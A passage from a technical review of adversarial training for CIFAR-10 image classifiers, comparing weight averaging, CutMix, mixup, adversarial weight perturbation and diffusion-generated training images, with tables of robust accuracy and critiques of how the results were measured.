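Rebuffi and colleagues start from the idea that an averaged network behaves like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. If a network's output changes almost linearly with its weights θ, then averaging the weights of several checkpoints gives nearly the same output as averaging their predictions:

$$f\Big(x;\sum_k a_k\theta_k\Big)\approx\sum_k a_k\, f(x;\theta_k),\qquad \sum_k a_k=1$$

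An ensemble helps most when its members are equally robust but fail on different images. Once robust overfitting begins, the members are no longer equally robust, because the average includes more and more checkpoints that have lost robustness. An augmentation that delays overfitting should therefore make averaging more useful, even if it doesn't improve any single checkpoint.

The linearity assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Adversarially trained networks tend to respond linearly to small changes in the image, but the formula requires linearity in the weights. The approximation also fails when the checkpoints' weights are far apart. Just after the learning rate drops, the averaged network briefly loses accuracy, which Rebuffi and colleagues attribute to averaging very different weights.

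Training with 500,000 additional photographs gives early support to the hypothesis that weight averaging helps more when there is less robust overfitting. With the extra data, robust overfitting disappears and averaging still raises robust accuracy. This evidence is weak, because the hypothesis predicts a larger gain than in training without extra data, and Gowal and colleagues had measured a smaller one. Augmentation allows a better test because it reduces overfitting without adding any images.

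### Cutout, CutMix and mixup

The standard augmentation, pad-and-crop, adds four pixels to each side of the image and cuts out a random 32 × 32 square. Rebuffi and colleagues compared it mainly with three others:

- Cutout uses a patch 16 pixels wide by default and fills it with the average colour of the dataset.
- CutMix fills the patch with part of another training image and divides the label between the two classes according to area. The size of the patch varies at random.
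- Mixup blends two whole images and their labels, giving x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂. The program draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 0.2, λ is usually close to 0 or 1, so most blends look much like one of the two originals.

The augmentation has to come before the attack. If it comes after, the new patch overwrites part of the perturbation, and the network trains on a weaker attack.

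### With and without averaging

The comparison uses a WRN-28-10 with SiLU activations, trained with TRADES for 400 epochs. The learning rate falls tenfold two thirds of the way through training. The number of runs, the choice of checkpoint and the final attacks follow Gowal and colleagues' study. A dash marks a result that the papers show only in a graph.

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain from averaging |
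|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.47 |
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.78 |
| Cutout | – | – | 2.05 |
| Mixup | – | 55.62% | up to 5.79 |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% | 4.97 |

(The 52.53% for CutMix follows from the reported lead of an ensemble over a single network. For mixup with averaging, the paper's main text implies 55.35% instead of 55.62%.)

Replacing pad-and-crop with CutMix lowers robust accuracy by 1.13 points without weight averaging but raises it by 3.06 points with averaging, a difference of 4.19 points. Rebuffi and colleagues trained each of the two averaged networks ten times and found spreads of ±0.39 points for pad-and-crop and ±0.24 for CutMix. If the networks without averaging vary as much, seed noise gives the 4.19-point difference a standard deviation of at most 0.65 points, which is far too small for chance to explain the effect.

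The training curves also fit the hypothesis. Without weight averaging, robust accuracy under PGD-40 falls after the learning-rate drop with pad-and-crop and Cutout, but holds steady with mixup and CutMix, the two augmentations that gain most from averaging.

The top row of the table doesn't fit the hypothesis. A network trained without augmentation should overfit most and gain least from averaging, yet averaging adds 7.5 points. This is possibly because the network overfits before the learning rate drops, so early stopping picks a checkpoint from the noisy part of training, when the rate is still high. Averaging smooths out that noise, much as a lower learning rate would, and it had a similar early benefit in Gowal and colleagues' baseline. Averaging may therefore also help in a way the hypothesis doesn't cover.

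The hypothesis also doesn't predict which augmentation ends up best. Cutout gains less from averaging than mixup does but still ends up better, because its best checkpoint was already better before averaging.

Mixup's poor results are partly due to tuning. Rice and colleagues chose α = 1.4, which blends images heavily, but Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust accuracy was highest at α = 0.2 and fell as α rose. Even when tuned, mixup without weight averaging gave lower robust accuracy than pad-and-crop. Cutout worked best with patches 18 to 20 pixels wide, which cover about a third of the image. For CutMix, the best fixed patch size depended on whether weights were averaged.

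The preprint and the conference paper report different results for ready-made augmentation policies. In the preprint, AutoAugment and RandAugment reduce robust accuracy even with averaging. In the paper, both beat pad-and-crop, with robust accuracy of 55.68% for AutoAugment and 55.46% for RandAugment. The new RandAugment result comes from a different implementation and a search over its two settings, which were originally tuned for ordinary training. Removing three of its transformations raised the result to 56.51%, and adding CutMix raised it to 58.09%. This is 0.59 points above CutMix alone, only a little over twice the seed noise.

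### The step from 57.20% to 60.07%

CutMix improved every network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data. All the networks below use weight averaging.

| Network | Robust, pad-and-crop | Robust, CutMix | Gain | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.52% | 52.28% | 1.76 | −2.55 |
| ResNet-34 | 52.52% | 54.80% | 2.28 | −1.33 |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | 3.06 | +1.77 |
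| WRN-34-10 | 55.13% | 58.09% | 2.96 | +1.29 |
| WRN-34-20 | 55.69% | 59.25% | 3.56 | +2.00 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 2.90 | +1.23 |

Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-70-16, trained with CutMix, raised the best result achieved without extra data to 60.07%, from Gowal and colleagues' 57.20%. When Rebuffi and colleagues retrained the earlier network in their own set-up, which includes longer training, it scored 57.17%, so the switch to CutMix explains practically the whole gain.

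Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain. The record network keeps 62.65% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD, and the targeted version lowers this to 60.07%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, finds no further errors.

The gains vary on other datasets. With a WRN-28-10, CutMix adds 1.75 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.00 on Tiny ImageNet, but only 0.49 on the SVHN house numbers, which is hard to distinguish from seed noise. Rebuffi and colleagues had expected little gain on SVHN because its images often show several digits, so a pasted patch can add a digit that doesn't match the label.

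### Evidence on why CutMix works

Rebuffi and colleagues tested the ensemble idea directly by training two networks independently and averaging their predictions. Two CutMix networks together reached 56.35%, 3.82 points above one alone. Two pad-and-crop networks reached 55.69%, a gain of 1.25 points. They conclude that CutMix produces networks whose mistakes differ more.

However, the two gains are measured from different starting points. The single pad-and-crop network's 54.44% is with weight averaging, while the single CutMix network's 52.53% must be without it. Measured against the pad-and-crop network without averaging, the pad-and-crop ensemble gains 2.03 points. CutMix still benefits more from ensembling, but the difference is smaller than in the published comparison. Averaging the weights within one CutMix run gives 57.50%, which is also higher than the result of averaging the predictions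 of two separate runs.

Checkpoints from a single run also differ in which images they misclassify. Rebuffi and colleagues took three from a CutMix run, all with about the same robust accuracy. When the 10,000 test images were attacked, each checkpoint misclassified an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly. An ensemble can correct such errors. However, the paper gives no matching count for pad-and-crop, so it doesn't establish that CutMix makes checkpoints more varied.

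The clearest test of the hypothesis varies how far back the average reaches, and the results match the prediction. With CutMix, robust accuracy rises with every increase in the decay rate τ up to 0.999, where the average covers about 1,000 steps, or ten epochs. With pad-and-crop, it peaks at τ = 0.9925, or about 130 steps, then declines as overfitted checkpoints enter the average. The main comparison uses τ = 0.999 throughout, which puts pad-and-crop at a disadvantage, so CutMix's lead over a fully tuned baseline is somewhat smaller than three points.

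In the preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images from each augmentation and searched for the most similar image to each among the training images, the test images and the other augmented images. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. The closest match was a test image for less than 0.4% of the mixup and Cutout images, 4.5% of the CutMix images and 29% of the additional web photographs. About as many of the web photographs were closest to a training image. CutMix images are thus more novel than mixup and Cutout images, but far less novel than real photographs.

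They also suggest that augmentation for robustness should preserve fine local detail, which CutMix does within each patch and mixup does not. To support this, they trained networks with one RandAugment transformation at a time. Inverting the colours gave results 5 to 7 points below the median of the fifteen transformations, and reducing the number of colour levels gave results up to 4 points below it. But inverting an image leaves every edge in place, so its bad result is weak evidence about local detail.

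### Flatter loss surfaces

Wu and colleagues had offered another explanation a year earlier, based on how flat the loss is around the trained weights. They moved a network's weights in random directions and measured the loss on images attacked anew at each point. In a 200-epoch run, the loss surface stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then sharpened as the gap between training and test accuracy widened. TRADES, MART, early stopping and training with extra photographs all led to flatter surfaces than plain PGD-AT.

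Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), attacks the weights as well as the images. With ρ(w) as the loss on attacked images, it solves

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v}\;\rho(w+v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert v_l\rVert\le\gamma\,\lVert w_l\rVert\ \text{for each layer } l$$

For each batch, the program first finds perturbations of the images with PGD. It then takes one gradient step on the weights to raise the loss over the whole batch, limiting the step to a fraction γ of each layer's size, such as 0.5%. Finally, it computes the training gradient at these perturbed weights and applies it to the original ones. This adds about 8% to the training time.

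On the 18-layer network, AWP raised the best accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.79% to 55.39%. On Wide ResNets, Wu and colleagues also tested with AutoAttack:

| Training method | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| TRADES with additional photographs | 59.53% | 60.05% |

The three-point gain from adding AWP to TRADES is probably too high. The 53.08% baseline equals the leaderboard score of the original TRADES network, which used a lower weight decay than the AWP network's 5 × 10⁻⁴. Pang and colleagues reached 54.28% with TRADES at that higher value, which would reduce AWP's gain to about 1.9 points. All the figures are also the highest scores across checkpoints, with no mention of held-out images. AWP's gain is smallest with additional photographs, as expected if AWP and the extra data reduce the same overfitting.

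Wu and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. First, they replaced the worst-case perturbation of the weights with a random one to see whether any perturbation would have the same effect. The random perturbation flattened the loss surface to a similar degree only when it was as large as the weights themselves, which made the network hard to train. Second, they tested whether ordinary regularisation would work as well by training the same network with L1 and L2 penalties, Cutout and mixup, using the settings that Rice and colleagues had found best. None of the four beat early stopping. Wu and colleagues did not combine any of these methods with weight averaging, so this part of the study, like earlier work, does not show whether they would help in that combination.

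Flatness alone doesn't make a network robust. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, early stopping gave the flattest loss surface but not the highest robust accuracy, because the network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images, 20 points less than at the end of a full run. A good recipe has to let training continue without overfitting, and AWP and CutMix with weight averaging both do this. The flatness account and the ensemble account may well describe the same process, since averaging weights works only if the loss stays low between the checkpoints. The experiments can't separate the two accounts, because Wu and colleagues did not average weights, and Rebuffi and colleagues plotted the loss around images but not around the weights.

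### Smoothing by averaging and self-distillation

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined weight averaging with knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to match the output probabilities of another network, called the teacher. These probabilities are a softer target than a single correct label because they are spread across every plausible class. They used two teachers, one trained adversarially and one trained in the ordinary way, and started averaging at the first drop in the learning rate, when overfitting begins. In their account, distillation smooths the network's outputs and averaging smooths its weights, and together they reduce robust overfitting without new augmentation.

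To check that the benefit was general, they repeated the experiment on five datasets and with three training methods, including PGD-AT and TRADES. To rule out gradient masking, they tested their networks on perturbations computed for other networks. These transferred attacks don't depend on the tested network's gradients, so they can expose masking, but they are usually too weak to measure robustness precisely.

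Researchers disagree about whether all the parts are necessary. Chen and colleagues treated averaging and the ordinary teacher as essential additions to distillation from a robust teacher. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that distillation from a robust teacher alone prevents robust overfitting if its settings are well tuned, and that the benefit of averaging may depend strongly on its starting epoch and decay rate. An ablation can thus make one ingredient look essential because another is badly tuned.

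### Augmentation without averaging

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, argue that earlier augmentations failed because they were the wrong kind, and that a suitable one needs no averaging. They describe an augmentation by its hardness and its diversity. Hardness is a ratio of robust accuracies, both measured on a network M that was trained without augmentation:

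$$\text{hardness}=\frac{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the augmented test images}}$$

A value above 1 means the augmentation makes images easier to attack. Diversity is the number of different versions of one image that the augmentation can make.

The hardness and diversity of augmented images usually rise together, so Li and Spratling varied each while holding the other fixed. To isolate hardness, they set twelve transformations to matching levels of hardness and removed the randomness. Cutout, for example, blanked out the same patch in every image throughout training. As hardness increased, robust overfitting shrank steadily. Robust accuracy at the end of training rose at first, then fell once the images became too hard for the network to fit. Clean accuracy began to fall earlier. The best level of hardness depended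 strongly on network size.

One experiment isolated diversity by keeping hardness constant while the program chose from a growing pool of up to ten transformations. Both clean and robust accuracy at the end of training rose with the size of the pool. Moving Cutout's patch around the image had a similar effect. Varying the strength of a transformation around a fixed average clearly improved robustness only for Cutout, cropping and rotation.

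Most of these experiments used PGD-50, which can give misleading estimates of robustness for models trained with augmentation. Tack and colleagues had reported a large gain from AutoAugment, but when Li and Spratling tested it with AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 48.71%, compared with 48.21% for standard augmentation with early stopping. Li and Spratling therefore used AutoAttack to compare combined augmentations.

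Li and Spratling's own scheme, IDBH, flips the image, crops it, changes its colour or shape, and erases a random patch, each with a set probability. The cropping step removes a random number of rows and columns from each side and moves the remainder to a random position. Robust accuracy at the end of training with IDBH was significantly higher than with standard augmentation and early stopping. This comparison uses IDBH's final checkpoint, so IDBH gains no advantage from selecting the best checkpoint on the test images, as Li and Spratling did elsewhere.

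This result narrows Rebuffi and colleagues' claim but doesn't overturn it. Both groups found that Cutout and CutMix fail to improve robust accuracy without averaging, and Li and Spratling report that IDBH does better when averaging is added. In a separate test, *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports that a network trained with IDBH has 51.54% robust accuracy under the stronger of two attacks, and 52.30% with averaging. This gain of 0.76 points is small even though the run showed no robust overfitting. Preventing overfitting is evidently not enough for averaging to produce a large gain, perhaps because the checkpoints in that recipe are too similar to each other.

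### What one-at-a-time ablations missed

Early research groups tested augmentation in recipes without weight averaging, where Cutout, CutMix and mixup don't help. Their measurements were correct, but they mistakenly treated the result as a general property of augmentation. Gowal and colleagues measured both weight averaging and AutoAugment in the same study. Averaging helped and AutoAugment didn't, so they kept only averaging. In Rebuffi and colleagues' recipe, adding AutoAugment to a weight-averaged network gains 1.2 points.

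Averaging leaves the training run unchanged, so a single run yields both the ordinary and the averaged network. Gowal and colleagues could therefore have tested averaging with every augmentation by doing little more than some additional evaluation.

Augmentations also interact with each other. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) tested RandAugment's transformations one at a time on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes. Only the contrast change improved robustness by itself. Three others clearly reduced it, but including them in the full pool that RandAugment samples from still helped. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) examined five augmentation methods and found that newer ones improve robustness when combined with classical changes such as flips and rotations, but reduce it when used alone.

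CutMix with weight averaging does not always help. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 web photographs, CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised that of the larger WRN-70-16 from 65.88% to 66.56%. They think the smaller network lacks the capacity to use both the photographs and the augmented images. Testing only the WRN-28-10 would again have suggested that augmentation doesn't help.

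## Generated training images

CutMix images stay close to the training photographs. Web photographs help more, but they come from outside CIFAR-10. A generative model, which learns to produce new images resembling its training images, can supply varied images without outside photographs if it trains only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A substitute for web photographs is also useful because the 80 Million Tiny Images collection has been withdrawn for containing offensive images.

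### Why images without outside information can help

A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 has no information about cats or trucks beyond what its training photographs and its own design contain, but adversarial training makes poor use of those photographs. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that at the end of a run without generated images, robust accuracy was almost 60 points higher on the training images than on the test images. The network had fitted the regions around the 50,000 training images and learned much less about the images in between. An ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs labels about 95% of new images correctly, so the photographs contain enough information to label most of those in-between images. A generative model supplies them, using assumptions about how images vary that come from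 its architecture and training method.

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* applies the 2019 pseudo-label method to images from a generative model instead of photographs from the web. The generative model and an ordinary classifier are both trained on the 50,000 original training images. The classifier then labels each generated image, and every batch for adversarial training mixes original and generated images in a fixed proportion. The CIFAR-10 experiments use the TRADES loss.

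Gowal and colleagues also worked out when generated images would be as good as unlimited real ones. For a network of limited size, this holds if the classifier c labels every realistic image correctly and the generator G produces images with the same probabilities as the real source, because the two training problems are then identical. For a network of unlimited size, G only has to give every kind of realistic image some chance of appearing and never produce an adversarial example for c. Such a network can fit all its training data, so perfect robustness on the generated images implies perfect robustness on the real ones. The theory therefore predicts that a poor generator harms small networks most.

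Real experiments don't meet these conditions, and the theory doesn't give the number of images needed. Accurate labels matter less than the first condition suggests. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with a million generated images and reached 60.73% robust accuracy when the classifier that labelled the images was 95.68% accurate, and 58.15% when it was 74.47% accurate. Without generated images, the model reached 54.44%.

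Generative models may be useful for more than producing images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains from aligning the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model during adversarial training.

### The first million diffusion images

Rebuffi and colleagues compared three generators in their 2021 preprint. The denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images while another is trained to tell them from real ones. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to rebuild images from compact codes and makes new images by decoding random codes. Each generator supplied a million images, 100,000 per class.

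On a WRN-28-10 with weight averaging, the DDPM images added 6.29 points of robust accuracy at the best mix of original and generated images. BigGAN images added 1.55 and VDVAE images 1.07. Only the DDPM images prevented robust overfitting.

The similarity measurements that showed CutMix images to be so close to the training set also fit this ranking. About 20% of DDPM images were closest to a test image and 22% to a training image, compared with 29% and 30% of the web photographs. At least three quarters of the BigGAN and VDVAE images were closest to another image from the same generator, which suggests that they were either unrealistic or too similar to each other.

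Rebuffi and colleagues also trained with CutMix, with generated images and with both, so all four combinations are available for two networks.

| Network | Neither | CutMix | Generated images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | 60.73% | 60.73% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 63.58% | 64.20% |

CutMix adds about three points to either network when training uses no generated images, but with generated images it adds nothing to the smaller network and 0.62 points to the larger one. Generated images thus reduce the gain from CutMix by 3.06 points in the smaller network and 2.28 in the larger, several times what seed noise would produce. Evidently both methods compensate for much the same shortage of varied data, and generated images do so more effectively.

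The runs with generated images also used larger batches and perhaps more epochs (the preprint lists 800 and the later paper 400 for what appear to be the same networks). Longer training can't explain the gain. Wang and colleagues found that, without generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.57% to 53.13%, even with early stopping.

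The DDPM images provided about three quarters of the benefit of 500,000 web photographs, which brought the WRN-28-10 to 63.05%.

### Five generators and a measure of image quality

Gowal and colleagues added two more sources of images, StyleGAN2, which is a newer generative adversarial network, and a deliberately crude control. To build the control, they reduced each of the 5,000 training images in a class to 200 coordinates, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to them, and drew new points from it. The resulting images are varied but extremely blurry.

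To measure image quality they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A standard image classifier called Inception turns each image into a list of features. FID compares the mean m and covariance matrix C of those features for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g):

$$\text{FID}=\lVert m_r-m_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(C_r+C_g-2\,(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

A lower value means the two sets of images are statistically more alike. The table also shows how often a generated image's closest match, measured in the same features, came from the training set, the test set or the other generated images. For an ideal generator, each share would be a third. The robust accuracy is that of a WRN-28-10 trained on the best mix of real and generated images, compared with 54.44% without generated images.

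| Source of images | FID | Closest to training image | Closest to test image | Closest to generated image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 60.73% |

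The Gaussian images add 0.93 points, only a little over twice the spread between baseline runs (±0.39), but every mix with 50% to 90% original images gave some improvement, so a small effect is likely. These images contain only each class's average appearance and the main ways it varies, so a small part of the benefit of extra data, about a seventh of what the DDPM images add, doesn't depend on realistic images.

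FID doesn't fully predict how useful generated images are for training. StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, yet training on its images gives 2.6 points less robust accuracy. A generator that copied the training set would get an almost perfect FID while adding nothing new. Gowal and colleagues point to signs of slight memorisation in StyleGAN2, whose images are closest to training images a little more often than to test images. But that difference is under one percentage point, which seems small for such a large gap in robust accuracy.

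Training a network only on generated images shows more clearly what is wrong with the weaker generators. A WRN-28-10 trained on BigGAN images alone reached about 95% robust accuracy on fresh BigGAN images but only 43.34% on the CIFAR-10 test set. BigGAN images are apparently so uniform that they are easy to classify robustly. The same architecture trained on DDPM images alone reached about 64% on fresh DDPM images and 58.43% on the test set, four points more than it reached with the original photographs alone.

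On the SVHN house numbers, where CutMix had barely helped, a million DDPM images raised robust accuracy from 56.83% to 60.90%.

The largest run used 100 million DDPM images and trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 400. Robust accuracy rose from 60.73% to 63.38% for the WRN-28-10 and from 63.58% to 66.10% for the WRN-70-16. The number of images and the length of training both increased, so these results don't separate their effects.

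### A better diffusion model

Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with the elucidating diffusion model (EDM), a 2022 design that produces better images in only about 20 steps. People can't see the improvement, but EDM has an FID below 2, compared with just over 3 for DDPM. They used a class-conditional version of EDM, which receives a class as input, so each image comes with its label. To build sets of one million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

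The paper's standard experiment trains a WRN-28-10 with TRADES, weight averaging and one million generated images for 400 epochs, in batches of 512. Five runs gave a robust accuracy of 63.35% ± 0.12, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points. Each epoch is 50,000 images. With the usual mix, 35,000 of them are generated, so adding generated images doesn't lengthen training.

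Several of their experiments vary only the source of the million images.

| Diffusion model | Source of labels | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, original sampling method | classifier | 10.06 | 60.53% |
| Older model, EDM's sampling method | classifier | 2.98 | 61.46% |
| EDM, not class-conditional | classifier | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| EDM, class-conditional, 10 steps | generator | 2.48 | 62.81% |
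| EDM, class-conditional, 20 steps | generator | 1.82 | 63.35% |

The first two rows use the same trained diffusion model and differ only in how it turns noise into images, so the gain of 0.93 points comes from image quality. Wang and colleagues conclude that a lower FID leads to higher robustness. In the fourth row, however, the class-conditional EDM with only 10 steps has a worse FID than the unconditional one, but its images are more useful. Conditioning on the class must therefore help in a way that FID doesn't measure, perhaps by making the labels more accurate.

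FID is an even worse guide across different kinds of generator. With only five sampling steps, EDM's images have an FID of about 36, worse than those of VDVAE or BigGAN, yet training on them gives a robust accuracy between 57% and 58%. The older diffusion model has an FID of 10, compared with 2.57 for StyleGAN2, but its images give a robust accuracy more than two points higher. The training recipes differ somewhat between the two papers, but their baselines without generated images are within 0.1 points of each other. Diffusion models seem to help in a way that FID doesn't measure, plausibly through wider coverage of the real images.

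### Number of images and length of training

Wang and colleagues next varied the number of generated images while keeping the training length at 400 epochs.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
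| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 500,000 images. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limited capacity of the WRN-28-10, but training length also limits the gain. The network trains on 35,000 generated images per epoch, or 14 million draws over 400 epochs. Most of a 50-million-image set therefore goes unused, and training with a 20-million-image set is nearly the same. The last two rows should be almost equal whatever the network's capacity.

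Longer training does raise the plateau. With 20 million images and batches of 2,048, robust accuracy was 63.69% after 400 epochs, 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400. The number of images and the training length depend on each other, as a comparison at a fixed mix of 30% original images shows:

| | 400 epochs, batches of 512 | 800 epochs, batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million images | 63.35% | 63.96% |
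| 5 million images | 64.05% | 65.40% |

The longer schedule adds 0.61 points with one million images and 1.35 with five million. The interaction is 0.74 points, about three times its standard deviation from seed noise. With a small set, a longer run mostly repeats images that the network has already seen. (Batch size changed along with length, so the effect may not be due to length alone.)

### Which earlier tricks still help

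Early stopping no longer helps when there are enough generated images. Wang and colleagues found that, without generated images, the best checkpoint scored nine points higher than the last. With 200,000 images the difference was 0.8 points, and with 500,000 or more it was no larger than the variation between random seeds. In the runs with 20 million images, the final checkpoint was always within 0.3 points of the selected one and sometimes scored higher.

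None of the five augmentations tested improved on ordinary padding, cropping and flipping, which gave 63.35% robust accuracy. CutMix lowered it by 0.54 points, AutoAugment by 0.49 and RandAugment by 0.23, while Cutout and Li and Spratling's IDBH made no clear difference. These tests used only the WRN-28-10. The result may not carry over to the larger network that set the record, because Rebuffi and colleagues found a small benefit from CutMix on the WRN-70-16.

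Mild label smoothing, at a strength of 0.1, raised robust accuracy by 0.52 points, about three times the seed noise, and clean accuracy by 0.72 points. At 0.4, the gain in robust accuracy disappeared. DeepMind's 2020 experiments found that smoothing the pseudo-labels of web photographs was harmful, so the benefit may depend on where the labels come from.

As the TRADES weight β increased from 3 to 8, robust accuracy varied by no more than 0.32 points, while clean accuracy fell from 91.83% to 90.25%. With plentiful data, a researcher can therefore choose a lower β to keep more clean accuracy with little change in robust accuracy.

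With one million generated images, the best training mix contained 30% original images. With five million, 20% was better in all three comparisons, but only by 0.05 to 0.20 points, which could be chance.

The evidence on whether larger batches make the network more robust is contradictory. With five million images, robust accuracy rose from 63.90% for batches of 128 to 65.21% for 512 and 65.50% for 2,048. But elsewhere in the paper, a run with batches of 512 and apparently identical settings scored 64.05%, so some unstated setting must have differed. With 20 million images and 400 epochs, batches of 2,048 scored 63.69%, lower than the 64.27% for batches of 512. Larger batches do speed up training on several processors.

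### Separating quality from quantity

These experiments allow a rough division of the total gain for the WRN-28-10. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images only, early stopping | 54.37% | |
| Add 1 million images from the older diffusion model (FID 2.98) | 61.46% | 7.09 |
| Replace it with unconditional EDM | 62.45% | 0.99 |
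| Use class-conditional EDM | 63.35% | 0.90 |
| Use 20 million images | 64.27% | 0.92 |
| Train for 2,400 epochs, with batches of 2,048 and 80% generated images | 67.31% | 3.04 |

The first million generated images account for more than half of the total gain. Switching to the better generator and its labels adds 1.9 points when the number of images and training length are fixed. Using more images and training longer together add 4.0 points.

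Making the changes in a different order would give different shares, because the ingredients interact. The better generator, for example, seems to matter more in long runs. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 and the record network of Wang and colleagues have the same architecture, and both trained for 2,000 epochs in batches of 1,024. The first used 100 million DDPM images and reached 66.11% on RobustBench. The second used 50 million EDM images and reached 70.69%, raising the record by 4.58 points. For the WRN-28-10, the corresponding gap after 2,000 epochs is 3.84 points, about twice the 1.9 points measured in short runs.

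This comparison is less controlled than the table, since the two groups' recipes also differ in learning rate and other details, but the direction of the result makes sense. Generating more images reduces errors from a small sample but not errors from the generator itself, such as objects it never draws or draws wrongly. Once more images no longer help a long training run, the generator's quality limits robustness.

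With the better generator, synthetic images also outperformed collected ones. Trained for 800 epochs with a batch size of 1,024, the WRN-28-10 reached 63.96% with a million EDM images, compared with the 63.05% that Rebuffi and colleagues obtained with 500,000 web photographs.

### The "no external data" label

Wang and colleagues present their 70.69% as a result without external datasets, as RobustBench did for earlier networks trained on DDPM images. This description is literally correct for CIFAR-10, because the generator, the labelling classifier and the robust network all learned from the same 50,000 photographs.

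Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes taken from the much larger ImageNet, shows how much the label would hide if the generator had learned from other images. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 21.56% robust accuracy there without generated images. With a million images from an EDM trained only on Tiny ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reached 23.40%. With a million from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, they reached 31.30%. The gain was thus 1.8 points without outside photographs and 9.7 with them, although the classifier itself never saw an outside photograph in either case. (The mix of original and generated images also differed.)

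Even for CIFAR-10, the label "without external data" covers very different kinds of training. By 2023, every top-ranked network in that category used images generated by a DDPM, according to Wang and colleagues. A new loss or architecture tested on the original 50,000 images alone can't compete with those networks, however good it is. The record network also trained for about two weeks on eight A100 processors, judging from the reported time per epoch.

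### Whether synthetic images inflate robust accuracy

A more serious objection is that very large synthetic sets may inflate robustness estimates by blurring the boundary between training and test data. Pan and Yao (2026) make this argument in *FastAT Benchmark* and ban synthetic images from their comparison of fast training methods partly for this reason. They describe the bias as a possibility in one passage, but in another they write that recent work has shown it.

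Both passages cite a single 2025 conference paper, *Rethinking RobustBench*, by Pan, Tang, Li and Yao. The question in its title is whether the similarity between synthetic and test images is an "implicit information advantage" that inflates robustness scores. Pan and Yao also co-wrote *FastAT Benchmark*, so the citation isn't independent support, and *FastAT Benchmark* contains no experiment on the question.

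Generated images that resemble the test images are weak evidence that the test score is biased, meaning higher than the network would score on new photographs from the same source. A generator that has learned from the training set what CIFAR-10 photographs look like will produce images similar to both the test set and new photographs of the same kind, so a higher score would reflect a better network. Bias would require the generated images to resemble these 10,000 test images more than others like them.

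The measurements by Gowal and colleagues give no sign that information about the test images leaked into the generator. DDPM images were closest to a test image 29.17% of the time and to a training image 29.29% of the time. Leakage should make the first figure higher than the second. This check covers 10,000 images from one generator, so it can't rule out a small effect, and nobody has published the same figures for the EDM images behind the later records.

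Bias could still enter in two ways. If the training set contains near-copies of some test images, a generator might reproduce them many times, although networks trained without generated images would also benefit somewhat from those copies. Choosing settings by test accuracy can also introduce bias. Wang and colleagues selected checkpoints on held-out images, but they used test accuracy from their ablations to set the label smoothing, the mix and the number of sampling steps. Most neighbouring settings differ by a few tenths of a point, so this bias is probably small compared with a gain of 13 points.

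The direct test would be to attack the same networks on newly collected photographs and see whether those trained on synthetic images lose more accuracy than the others.

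## Comparisons that account for training compute

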